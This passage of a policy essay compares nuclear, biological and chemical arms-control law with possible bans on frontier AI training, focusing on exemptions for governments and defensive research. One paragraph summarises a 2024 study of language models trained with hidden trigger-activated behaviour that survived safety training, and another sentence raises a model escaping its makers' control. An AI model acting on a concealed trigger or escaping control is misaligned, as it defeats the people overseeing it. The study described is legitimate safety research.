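Acheson's committee, which included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, stressed in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the American government would decide when. Baruch said that manufacture would end once an adequate system of control was operating effectively and punishments had been agreed. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that if the plan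 failed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and would be in a favourable position.

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet raw materials, so the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was, give up very little and then walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

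Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order, banning atomic weapons first and setting up a system of control afterwards. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US House of Representatives, he wanted a convention under which all existing bombs would be destroyed within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would thus have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, and the Soviet government would have had to prosecute its own bomb-makers.

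While the delegates argued, the United States exploded two more bombs, on 1 and 25 July, in tests against a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that the first test had undermined belief that the Americans were serious when they talked about disarmament. Zaidi and Dafoe mention the tests as an example of rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted a bigger part in atomic policy. Quite possibly nobody in Washington meant the tests as a message to Moscow. If so, they are a good example of a military programme continuing for its own reasons during negotiations to end it.

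At the end of December the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, their stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the commission. The Soviet Union voted against a second report in September 1947, and in the summer of 1948 it vetoed all the commission's reports in the Security Council. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November.

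### How far the American bombs were to blame

Soviet leaders said that the problem was the retained American arsenal. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes both men. Truman's private view was close to what they supposed. He wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

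The dates suggest this was not the main cause. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He was responding to the bomb's existence and its use on Japan, and no timetable for giving it up could have changed that. He also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, who might have found targets for American bombers. In November 1946 he did approve Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they were to sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov had suggested them after the Americans attacked the Soviet position for ignoring control.

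The Americans had their own reasons to be half-hearted. Wu reports that the army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, which left the bomb as a substitute for troops in Europe. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb. Meanwhile the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics considered irrelevant because the real remedy against a great power that broke the treaty would have been war.

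Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This seems right. Even if the United States had offered to destroy its bombs first, it would still have had the plants and scientists to make more, and Stalin would still have had to stop his own programme and let inspectors in. He would probably have refused, or accepted and cheated. By keeping its arsenal, the United States gave him a strong public argument and a real grievance, but giving it up would most likely not have produced a treaty.

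ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the international monopoly's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which fits both governments. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That is a reasonable lesson, although the partial controls that came later left the great powers' own weapons programmes alone.

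### A ban that named the government

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946 (*Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, Udell, 1976), a week after the second Bikini test. Congress had spent months arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic programme, and it chose civilians. A new Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president, took over the Manhattan Project's plants, materials and bombs.

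The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the only legal owner of fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium or anything similar. Private owners had to give up what they had in return for compensation. It became a crime for "any person" to make an atomic weapon, or to produce fissionable material without authority. The normal maximum sentence was five years in prison, but someone who acted to harm the United States could be executed. A small exception covered research facilities that could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, rather like a FLOP threshold that exempts small AI training runs.

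American courts ordinarily presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government. Congress therefore defined the term in section 18 to include individuals, companies, institutions and "the United States or any agency thereof". The definition "shall not include the Commission" or its staff when they carry out their authorised duties. The War Department therefore needed permission to make plutonium, just as a chemical company did. The commission could ask a court for an injunction against any "person" about to break the law, but it seems unlikely that it would have sued the army, since both answered to the president.

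The Act exempted the commission but bound the rest of the government. Under section 6, the commission could make atomic weapons as long as the president gave express consent at least once a year. The president could direct it to deliver bombs to the armed forces, or could authorise the armed forces to make weapons themselves. An army or navy officer, active or retired, had to head the commission's military division. A committee of army and navy representatives could object to the commission's decisions and, if the secretary of war or of the navy agreed, take the dispute to the president.

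Without international control, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, all of them American, to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Civilian control of the American bombs didn't last in its original form. Truman refused in 1948 to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine to the air force, and by about 1960 the military held most of the stockpile.

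In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence because civilian nuclear power had begun to look worthwhile. The act's definition of "person" still includes government agencies other than the commission. The law is now part of *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which defines "Government agency" to include "any executive department", and so covers the Defense Department. Congress thus relaxed the private ban within eight years but kept weapons work in the state's hands.

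A ban on frontier AI could define "person" to include federal agencies and still allow exceptions for the military. The 1946 Act covered federal agencies, as the sentence suggested for the Sanders-Casar bill would, but it did not forbid officials to authorise exceptions. A Department of Artificial Intelligence with the same powers as the atomic commission could legally train frontier models for the Pentagon every year with the president's signature.

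The Act has a serious limitation, though, as evidence of what Congress would do about superintelligence. Congress wanted to keep the bomb and keep it out of private hands, and the Act made everything subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The sponsors of the 2026 bill say that nobody should have superintelligence. If they persuaded Congress of that, Congress would have no obvious reason to copy section 6. But the 1946 Act would be a very natural model if Congress mainly feared careless companies or foreign rivals.

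The Act also had a section that would suit a development monopoly. Under it, any later treaty would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, and the commission had to give "maximum effect" to the treaty's policies. If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan, the international monopoly could have replaced the American one without a new statute. Wu thinks this section may have shown other countries that the United States was ready for international control, but that the Act's strict secrecy may have made them doubt it.

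### Companies in the state's plants

Companies kept working in atomic energy despite the ban on private ownership. The Act let the commission hire them to produce fissionable material in plants the commission owned, an arrangement now called government-owned, contractor-operated. General Electric took over the plutonium works at Hanford in September 1946, Monsanto ran a laboratory at Oak Ridge, and the University of California continued to run Los Alamos. Of Lilienthal's four fellow consultants, one was a vice-president of General Electric and another was a vice-president of Monsanto.

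The contracts barred a contractor from passing work to another firm without permission and required it to report on what it did and accept frequent inspection. The FBI investigated anyone who would see secret data. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, so a company could not later turn its government work into a private monopoly.

A government could treat frontier AI the same way, by owning the data centre and the finished model and paying OpenAI or Anthropic to do the training. This would be a middle course between licensing a company's whole programme and building a state laboratory. However, the secrecy rules would have to prevent much more than they did in 1946. General Electric's engineers could not build a plutonium plant on their own, but an AI engineer who has learned a better training method can use it on any large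 set of chips, and the company would presumably keep plenty of those for permitted work. The company would also have a strong commercial reason to push the limits of those rules.

### Britain and Canada

The Act also shut out the allies who had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic energy, and in 1944 to continue after the war. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he took this to cover only basic science, not help with building plants. The Act then made wider help illegal, although, as Wu notes, the British believed they had been promised it. The Act barred the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government, and from exchanging information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

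Canada, which had supplied uranium and hosted part of the wartime research, kept its reactor programme and never built a bomb. Britain's project had restarted after Hiroshima, so the Act did not cause it, but losing American help strengthened the case for an independent bomb. Ministers decided in January 1947 to build one, and Britain tested it in October 1952. The United States resumed sharing weapons information in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

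The British therefore regained access largely by building the weapon themselves. If the United States banned private frontier training but kept a secret programme for its own agencies, its allies would be in a similar position. Most could not afford frontier training alone, but a group of them might be able to, and their best argument for doing it would be the American exemption.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

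The consultants of 1946 were hopeful because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the bomb. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, Barnard and colleagues wrote, protection would be "vastly more difficult". AI chips would be harder to control than uranium but easier than clay or iron. Only a few companies make the best ones and inspectors could count them, but ordinary businesses use them in huge numbers, and the same chips can train a model or run one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips that a given model needs. And anyone who has a model's file can copy it, whereas a second bomb needs a second load of plutonium.

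Even with uranium, it was hard to separate safe work from dangerous work. The consultants relied partly on "denaturing", a way of treating reactor fuel that was supposed to make it very hard to use in a bomb, but it didn't work as they hoped. Proposals to permit some very large AI training runs because of their stated purpose depend on a similar distinction, which has less basis in physics.

A private ban was also much cheaper in 1946 than it would be for frontier AI. The government had paid for the research and already owned nearly all of the plants, so Congress was mostly forbidding companies to enter a business that hardly existed. Frontier AI belongs to private companies with many customers. If Congress took over their data centres and models and paid "just compensation", as the Atomic Energy Act required, it would cost the government an enormous amount, and the companies would fight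 the law far harder than anyone fought the 1946 Act.

The balance between countries is more encouraging now than it was in 1946. Only one state had the bomb then, so any order of steps towards disarmament favoured one side. Today the United States and China both train advanced models, and they could stop on the same day without either having to disarm first. The United States would still have more computing power, and a Chinese negotiator might well see a freeze as Molotov saw the Baruch Plan, but the gap is much smaller than the one in 1946.

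However, a temporary exemption like the one in the Baruch Plan would be riskier for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. If the United States had kept making bombs during the transition, the Authority could have counted and dismantled them afterward. But a state that kept training frontier models could end the transition with a far more capable model, and nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy.

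## The Biological Weapons Convention and secret defensive research

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory, and that they planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Since 1975 the United States had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons completely. American officials said the convention allowed the projects because they were defensive, and did not claim that their agencies were exempt.

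The convention binds governments directly and has no clause excluding armed forces. But it does have a clause allowing work for protective purposes, and the argument over the three projects is probably the best public record of how far a government can stretch such a clause.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In Article I, each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain two categories of items. Paragraph 1 covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that no preventive, protective or other peaceful purpose justifies. Paragraph 2 covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed" to use those agents or toxins in war or for other hostile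 purposes.

Under paragraph 1, whether a dangerous germ is legal depends on what its owner wants it for. The drafters had little choice, because vaccine makers need the germ too. But unlike the later chemical weapons treaty, theirs sets no maximum quantity for protective work. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, conclude that judging whether a biodefence programme complies largely means judging intent, and that people's views of the enemy inevitably affect the answer.

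The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the convention as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". No international body inspects countries for compliance. A suspicious government can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The parties also ask one another for yearly declarations about their defensive programmes, but these are only politically binding, and Zanders and colleagues call the response generally poor.

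Article I does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden weapons, and an earlier British paper would have opened such research to international investigation. American and Soviet diplomats deliberately left the word out of the final text, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The omission suited existing American policy. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, a memorandum confined the remaining work to defence but expressly allowed research into "offensive aspects" that was necessary to decide what defences the country needed.

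American officials once read the convention more strictly. In 1989 the commander of the army's main biodefence laboratory told a Senate committee that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent or easier to spread. The text of Article I had not changed by the mid-2000s, but several American agencies were by then doing or planning work in those areas, according to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

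### The same test in American criminal law

Congress wrote the convention into domestic law in 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing any of these items in a type or quantity that a protective, research or other peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this as the broader prohibition, since prosecutors need not show that the owner wanted a weapon.

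The statute applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and a court might well decide that this includes government scientists, for the reasons given in Nardone, the wiretapping case. But the scientists would seldom need to dispute that the statute covers them, because they could say that their work was protective. A purpose test can therefore exempt military research without mentioning the military.

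The statute is also looser than the treaty. Paragraph 2 of Article I of the treaty, on weapons and delivery systems, has no exception for protective purposes, but Congress extended the exception to delivery systems. Enemark suggests this difference may have led officials to believe that building a model bomb was legitimate. Something similar could happen to a ban on frontier AI if diplomats agreed on an absolute prohibition and a legislature added an exception for defence when it wrote the treaty into national law.

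### Three projects and their lawyers

Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, described projects that three agencies had run with little coordination.

**Clear Vision** was a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) project started in 1997. The agency feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale and wanted to know how well it would work. Its spies failed to get one, so the agency had a replica built without a fuse and some other parts. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a military contractor, tested it with harmless substitutes for germs. CIA lawyers had approved the plan because its intent was defensive. The White House found out only after the project had begun, and a White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no violation. Officials argued the question again after the tests ended in 2000 but could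 not agree. A State Department official held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA stood by its legal position but ended the project.

**Bacchus** was a project of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. Its staff built a small production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. They wanted to learn whether a terrorist group or a hostile state could do the same, and whether the purchases would form a pattern intelligence agencies could notice. They found no such pattern. The plant made only a harmless substitute for a weapons agent. Zanders and colleagues report that legal reviews approved the project because it was defensive and nobody intended to produce a real agent. They attribute these reviews to the CIA, although Bacchus was a Pentagon project. According to Miller and colleagues,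 the Pentagon never told the White House about Bacchus.

**Jefferson** was a programme of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm. In 1997 Russian scientists published an account of an altered anthrax strain that resisted Russia's vaccine, at least in hamsters. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the different vaccine it gave American soldiers would protect them against the strain. Russia promised a sample but never sent one. The CIA planned to recreate the strain but then hesitated, because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan in 2001, and Pentagon lawyers said it complied with the convention. Enemark writes as though the agency had already made the strain, but Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said in September 2001 that it had not. Zanders and colleagues date the Pentagon's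 approval to October.

The United States declared more about its biodefence than most parties did. Zanders and colleagues cite a count of 18 declared facilities, based on data from 1998. But the United States had not declared Clear Vision, Bacchus or the site in Nevada. It had not declared the anthrax plan either, though it did not have to yet, because nobody had approved the work.

Clarke also said that all of the work had gone through heavy consultation between agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the account that the White House had never heard of Bacchus. Bill Clinton, who took a strong interest in germ weapons as president, received no briefing on any of the projects, according to former officials. So under a purpose test, an agency's own lawyers may be able to exempt its work without a decision by the head of government.

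### How outside experts divided

James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the *New York Times* that the research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such experiments could sometimes be justified, but that the government should do them openly. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger 2001) reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the official reading of the convention was a "gross misrepresentation".

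Enemark compares each project with the wording of Article I and finds that Clear Vision is the most likely breach. Paragraph 2 applies to what a device is "designed" to do, whatever its owner intends. In Enemark's example, a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if somebody wants it only for stirring paint. Enemark also quotes Leonard as explaining that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defensive purposes, since every country could then have built the parts of a complete weapon in the name of defence. This is hard to reconcile with "not illegal", unless Leonard thought that a model without a fuse was not a delivery device.

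Enemark's reading seems better. The CIA's best argument is that the replica had no fuse, but paragraph 2 covers "equipment" as well as weapons, and the replica was useful to the agency only because it copied how a real weapon worked.

Bacchus is harder to classify. It produced a small amount of a harmless substance, which fits comfortably within paragraph 1, but the plant lacked only a real germ, and someone could call it equipment for hostile use. Enemark considers its legality "at best questionable". He is least critical of the anthrax plan because testing a vaccine against a known threat is a protective purpose, though he has some doubts about any military-linked effort to defeat the vaccine that people would rely on.

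The project involving the most dangerous material has the strongest legal defence because paragraph 1 has a protective exception and paragraph 2 does not. The exception exists because dangerous germs, unlike bombs for spreading them, have peaceful uses.

Other governments said little in public. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that sympathy after the 11 September attacks kept American allies from showing their consternation openly. Leonard thought that marginal violations seldom become big issues unless some country takes them up for other reasons.

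### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union also joined the convention in 1975, and it built the largest germ-weapons programme in history while a member. Miller and colleagues describe entire cities devoted to the work and tens of thousands of employees. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which also made vaccines and medicines, ran much of the programme. The Soviet government insisted that its programme was defensive.

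The Soviet programme plainly breached the convention, while the legality of the American projects under Article I was debatable. No reading of "protective" covers mass production of germs for use in war, and Soviet officials knew this, which is why they needed a civilian front. The Soviet Union could have cheated in much the same way if the drafters had left out the protective exception, because it relied far more on the absence of inspections than on any ambiguity in the clause.

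But the exception did make the lie easier to tell. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to inspect the laboratory. They learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

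That year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. Some of the civilian visits took place, but the three governments never agreed on terms for the military visits. Russia kept its military laboratories closed to foreigners, even though it had admitted violating the convention.

### The inspection protocol

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. Under the March 2001 draft, each state would have reported its past weapons programmes and, every year, its biodefence work and most secure laboratories. A new organisation could have conducted up to 120 randomly chosen visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country, and investigated suspected violations.

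On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further attempt to negotiate one like it. Its stated reasons included the cost to its biotechnology companies and the likelihood that inspectors would miss a small hidden plant. It also argued that governments would expose sensitive information about their weaknesses if they had to declare their biodefence programmes fully, but that a cheat could hide a weapons programme in any facilities it was allowed to leave out. American officials thought nobody could resolve this dilemma.

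The draft protocol covered biodefence, so it might have exposed the secret projects. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting it. Asked about a connection, Clarke said "Absolutely not", but added that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense", which comes close to conceding the point. The United States had argued since 1991 that nobody could verify the convention, however, and it might have rejected the draft even without any secret projects. Inspectors in Nevada could have made the Pentagon explain Bacchus, but they could not have decided whether it was legal.

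In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, two hours before a review conference was due to end. The conference broke up without a final declaration, and the parties did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when they set up the current Working Group.

The United States has since softened its position, at least in words. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that American diplomats submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks, and that officials hardly mentioned verification at a lunchtime event in Geneva. An AI system could help governments compare declarations, but Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an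 AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that it cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

By the end of August 2026, the Working Group had provisionally agreed on about 93% of the text of its final report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would set up another group to work on compliance and verification, but it would not provide any inspectors. The United States has raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in this part of the text, and Russia and Iran have objected to other parts. The Working Group's last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

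### Making a sample of the threat

Most biodefence, such as buying masks or training doctors to recognise anthrax, does not require a government to make a weapon, and a foreign observer would not suspect it of making one. But when defenders need a sample of the threat to test their defences, their permitted work looks the same from outside as forbidden weapons work.

Zanders and colleagues list activities that specialists widely accept as possible signs of an offensive programme, including new disease strains, delivery systems and production plants. Together, the three American projects involved all of these. Officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. In 2005 the State Department accused China of maintaining an offensive programme, citing studies that Chinese military scientists had openly published.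 Enemark notes that American agencies were planning similar research at the time.

Leitenberg, writing for a Swedish peace institute in 1970, concluded that an expert could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but mostly by already knowing or suspecting what the whole national programme was for. He concedes that this reasoning is circular. Whether an observer sees American research as a vaccine test or a weapon depends on whether they trust the United States.

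### Training a dangerous model in order to study it

Suppose a state bans frontier training except for protective purposes. Its defence ministry trains a model that can break into computer networks unaided, to test whether its own networks would survive such an attack. Even if the officials are sincere, they would have a model that the ban was meant to prevent, built with the same chips and methods as one intended for attack.

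Researchers already build models that misbehave on purpose. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. These models were well short of superintelligence and stood in for a more dangerous system, much as Bacchus used a harmless substance in place of anthrax.

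Stand-ins work less well for studying abilities that appear only in the largest models. A ministry that wanted to know what a frontier model could do to its networks would eventually need a frontier model, just as the Pentagon thought it needed the real strain to test its vaccine. The anthrax plan is therefore the closest of the three projects to this kind of AI research.

In some ways the AI case is worse. Article I mentions quantities because a small sample is enough for testing a vaccine but far too little for a war. One copy of a model is enough for both testing and war, since anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies. The Defense Intelligence Agency would also have had little legitimate use for its strain after the tests, whereas the ministry could immediately use its model to write software and plan operations, so officials would be very tempted to keep it.

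Building a model for defense also doesn't reduce the harm it could do if it escapes its makers' control. The accident at Sverdlovsk would have been just as deadly if the laboratory had been working on vaccines. If nobody could control a superintelligence, nobody could safely build one for study, so an exception for defensive research would make no sense. The case for some exception is stronger for models that are dangerous mainly because people might misuse them.

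Frontier training is much harder to hide than biological work. Bacchus cost only $1.6 million, and its purchases attracted no attention. The negotiators of the 2001 protocol saw little value in limits on quantity, partly because germs multiply so quickly, but computing power doesn't multiply by itself. A ban could therefore let defenders build whatever they liked below a FLOP threshold and nothing above it, for any purpose. Under the British superintelligence bill, good intentions are already no defence to deliberate development. However, defenders would be able to study only models weaker than the ones a cheat might build.

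An international monopoly could reduce that disadvantage by making the dangerous samples itself, as Baruch wanted his Authority to do with atomic explosives, and then telling every member what to defend against. But an army that wanted to test its secret networks against the monopoly's model would have to show them to an international staff, and in 2001 the United States refused to reveal its weaknesses to a much less intrusive organisation.

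## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its limits on protective work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lets armies work on defence. Unlike the biological treaty, which relies on a test of purpose, it limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals a state may hold, restricts where the state may make them and sends inspectors to check. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, so governments will accept a numerical cap on their own militaries' defensive work, at least for a weapon they are ready to give up. The Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) points out that the United States was destroying its chemical weapons anyway. No great power is currently ready to give up frontier AI.

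### Purposes the convention permits

Under Article II, in the text published as the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

1. industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
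2. protective purposes, which must relate directly to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
3. military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
4. law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The negotiators also set fixed limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list of substances such as sarin and mustard gas that have little or no peaceful use.

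### One tonne per country

Part VI of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a state to hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Its total for all of these, including the army's share, may never exceed 1 tonne. It also may not acquire more than 1 tonne in a year, counting production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks.

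The annex also restricts where a state may make the chemicals:

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The national total of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
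| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a hospital laboratory can make a few grams of the most tightly controlled chemicals without telling the inspectors, but a defence laboratory can't. The European and Korean AI laws instead set looser rules for the military than for civilians.

The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. To exceed the ceiling quickly, a government would have to rebuild the plant, which inspectors would probably notice.

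A state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. The declaration gives the location and a technical description and, for the single small-scale facility, includes an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. The state must agree inspection procedures with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) before the facility opens. Each year it then files a forecast at least 90 days before the year begins and a report within 90 days of the year's end. The report covers what the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere, and for what purpose. Inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility they mainly check the quantities. At the further protective facility they must also check that the amounts are consistent with the declared need and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical.

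This system has worked fairly well. By the end of October 1997, six months after the convention took effect, inspectors had visited 23 sites that made small amounts of highly toxic chemicals for permitted purposes (Amy Smithson, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). The Arms Control Association counts 125 inspections of single small-scale facilities by February 2004. Robert Mathews, an Australian who helped draft the convention, writes that inspections of permitted chemical activities mostly went smoothly, with full cooperation from the governments involved.

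A state can breach the convention while staying under the one-tonne ceiling. Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of about 2005 on the convention's challenge inspections, explains that a state is in breach as soon as it makes more of a chemical than its permitted purpose can justify, even if the amount is militarily trivial. The ceiling makes the rule easier to verify because inspectors can check it by weighing the chemical, without having to argue about whether the amount is justified.

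A fixed list also goes out of date. The members first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The year before, someone had used an unlisted Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, an attack that Britain blamed on Russia. The general ban had always covered such agents, but the tonne limit and the single-facility rule did not apply to them until they were listed.

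### Challenge inspections

Limits on a declared laboratory achieve little if the army also has an undeclared one. The convention therefore lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, including military bases.

According to Asada, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it, so absences and abstentions in effect count in its favour. The challenged state has no right to refuse, but it can delay the inspectors' entry for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, that gives it about five days to prepare.

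The state can also insist on managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect the site's secrets. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to show that anything hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. Britain tested managed access at its own government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) cites a Foreign Office official who reported that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if the staff prepared carefully. These were friendly exercises with teams of about ten, so they are better evidence that a cooperative government can protect its secrets than that inspectors can detect violations by an uncooperative one.

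### The president's power to refuse

The American implementing law of 1998 makes it unlawful for "any person" to wilfully refuse an inspection. The next section, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country. The president need only determine that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The denial must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the section sets no time limit and does not require the president to consult Congress.

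The law also requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if consent is withheld. The convention permits this because it lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. But it does not let a state refuse an inspection on security grounds, and Asada concludes that the United States would be in breach if a president used the power to do so.

The Senate debated the bill on 23 May 1997, a month after approving the convention by 74 votes to 26 (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, 1997). Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said that the bill advanced national security and protected constitutional rights, but the merits he listed were its provisions on warrants, business secrets and compensation for lost property. Pete Domenici praised it for shielding federal installations as well as companies from frivolous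 challenges. Joe Biden objected that the president's power to refuse inspections conflicted with the convention the Senate had just approved. Even if no president ever used the power, he said, it would encourage other countries to refuse inspections, and the Chinese would "seize upon the precedent".

Biden still supported the bill, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. Opponents of the clause hoped to remove it in negotiations with the House of Representatives, but in October 1998 the House added the Senate's text, unchanged, to a huge spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

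The military does not seem to have demanded this exemption. Smithson writes that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the convention's inspections, which they thought protected their secrets well enough, and that the objections came from members of Congress. In South Korea, by contrast, the intelligence service reportedly asked to be excluded from the AI law. Legislators can evidently also exempt agencies that were prepared to do without an exemption.

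Smithson, like Biden, predicted that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes". By 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia, China, India and even some American allies had threatened to copy the president's power and a related American rule that no sample may leave the country for analysis. It is less clear whether any of them did so. India's act of 2000 makes it an offence to refuse or obstruct an inspection, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, but that does not settle whether the Indian government itself could turn inspectors away. Some states instead bound their own governments. Kiribati's act of 2006, published by the legal database PacLII, has a section headed "Act binds the Republic", although Kiribati gave up little by this because it has no army.

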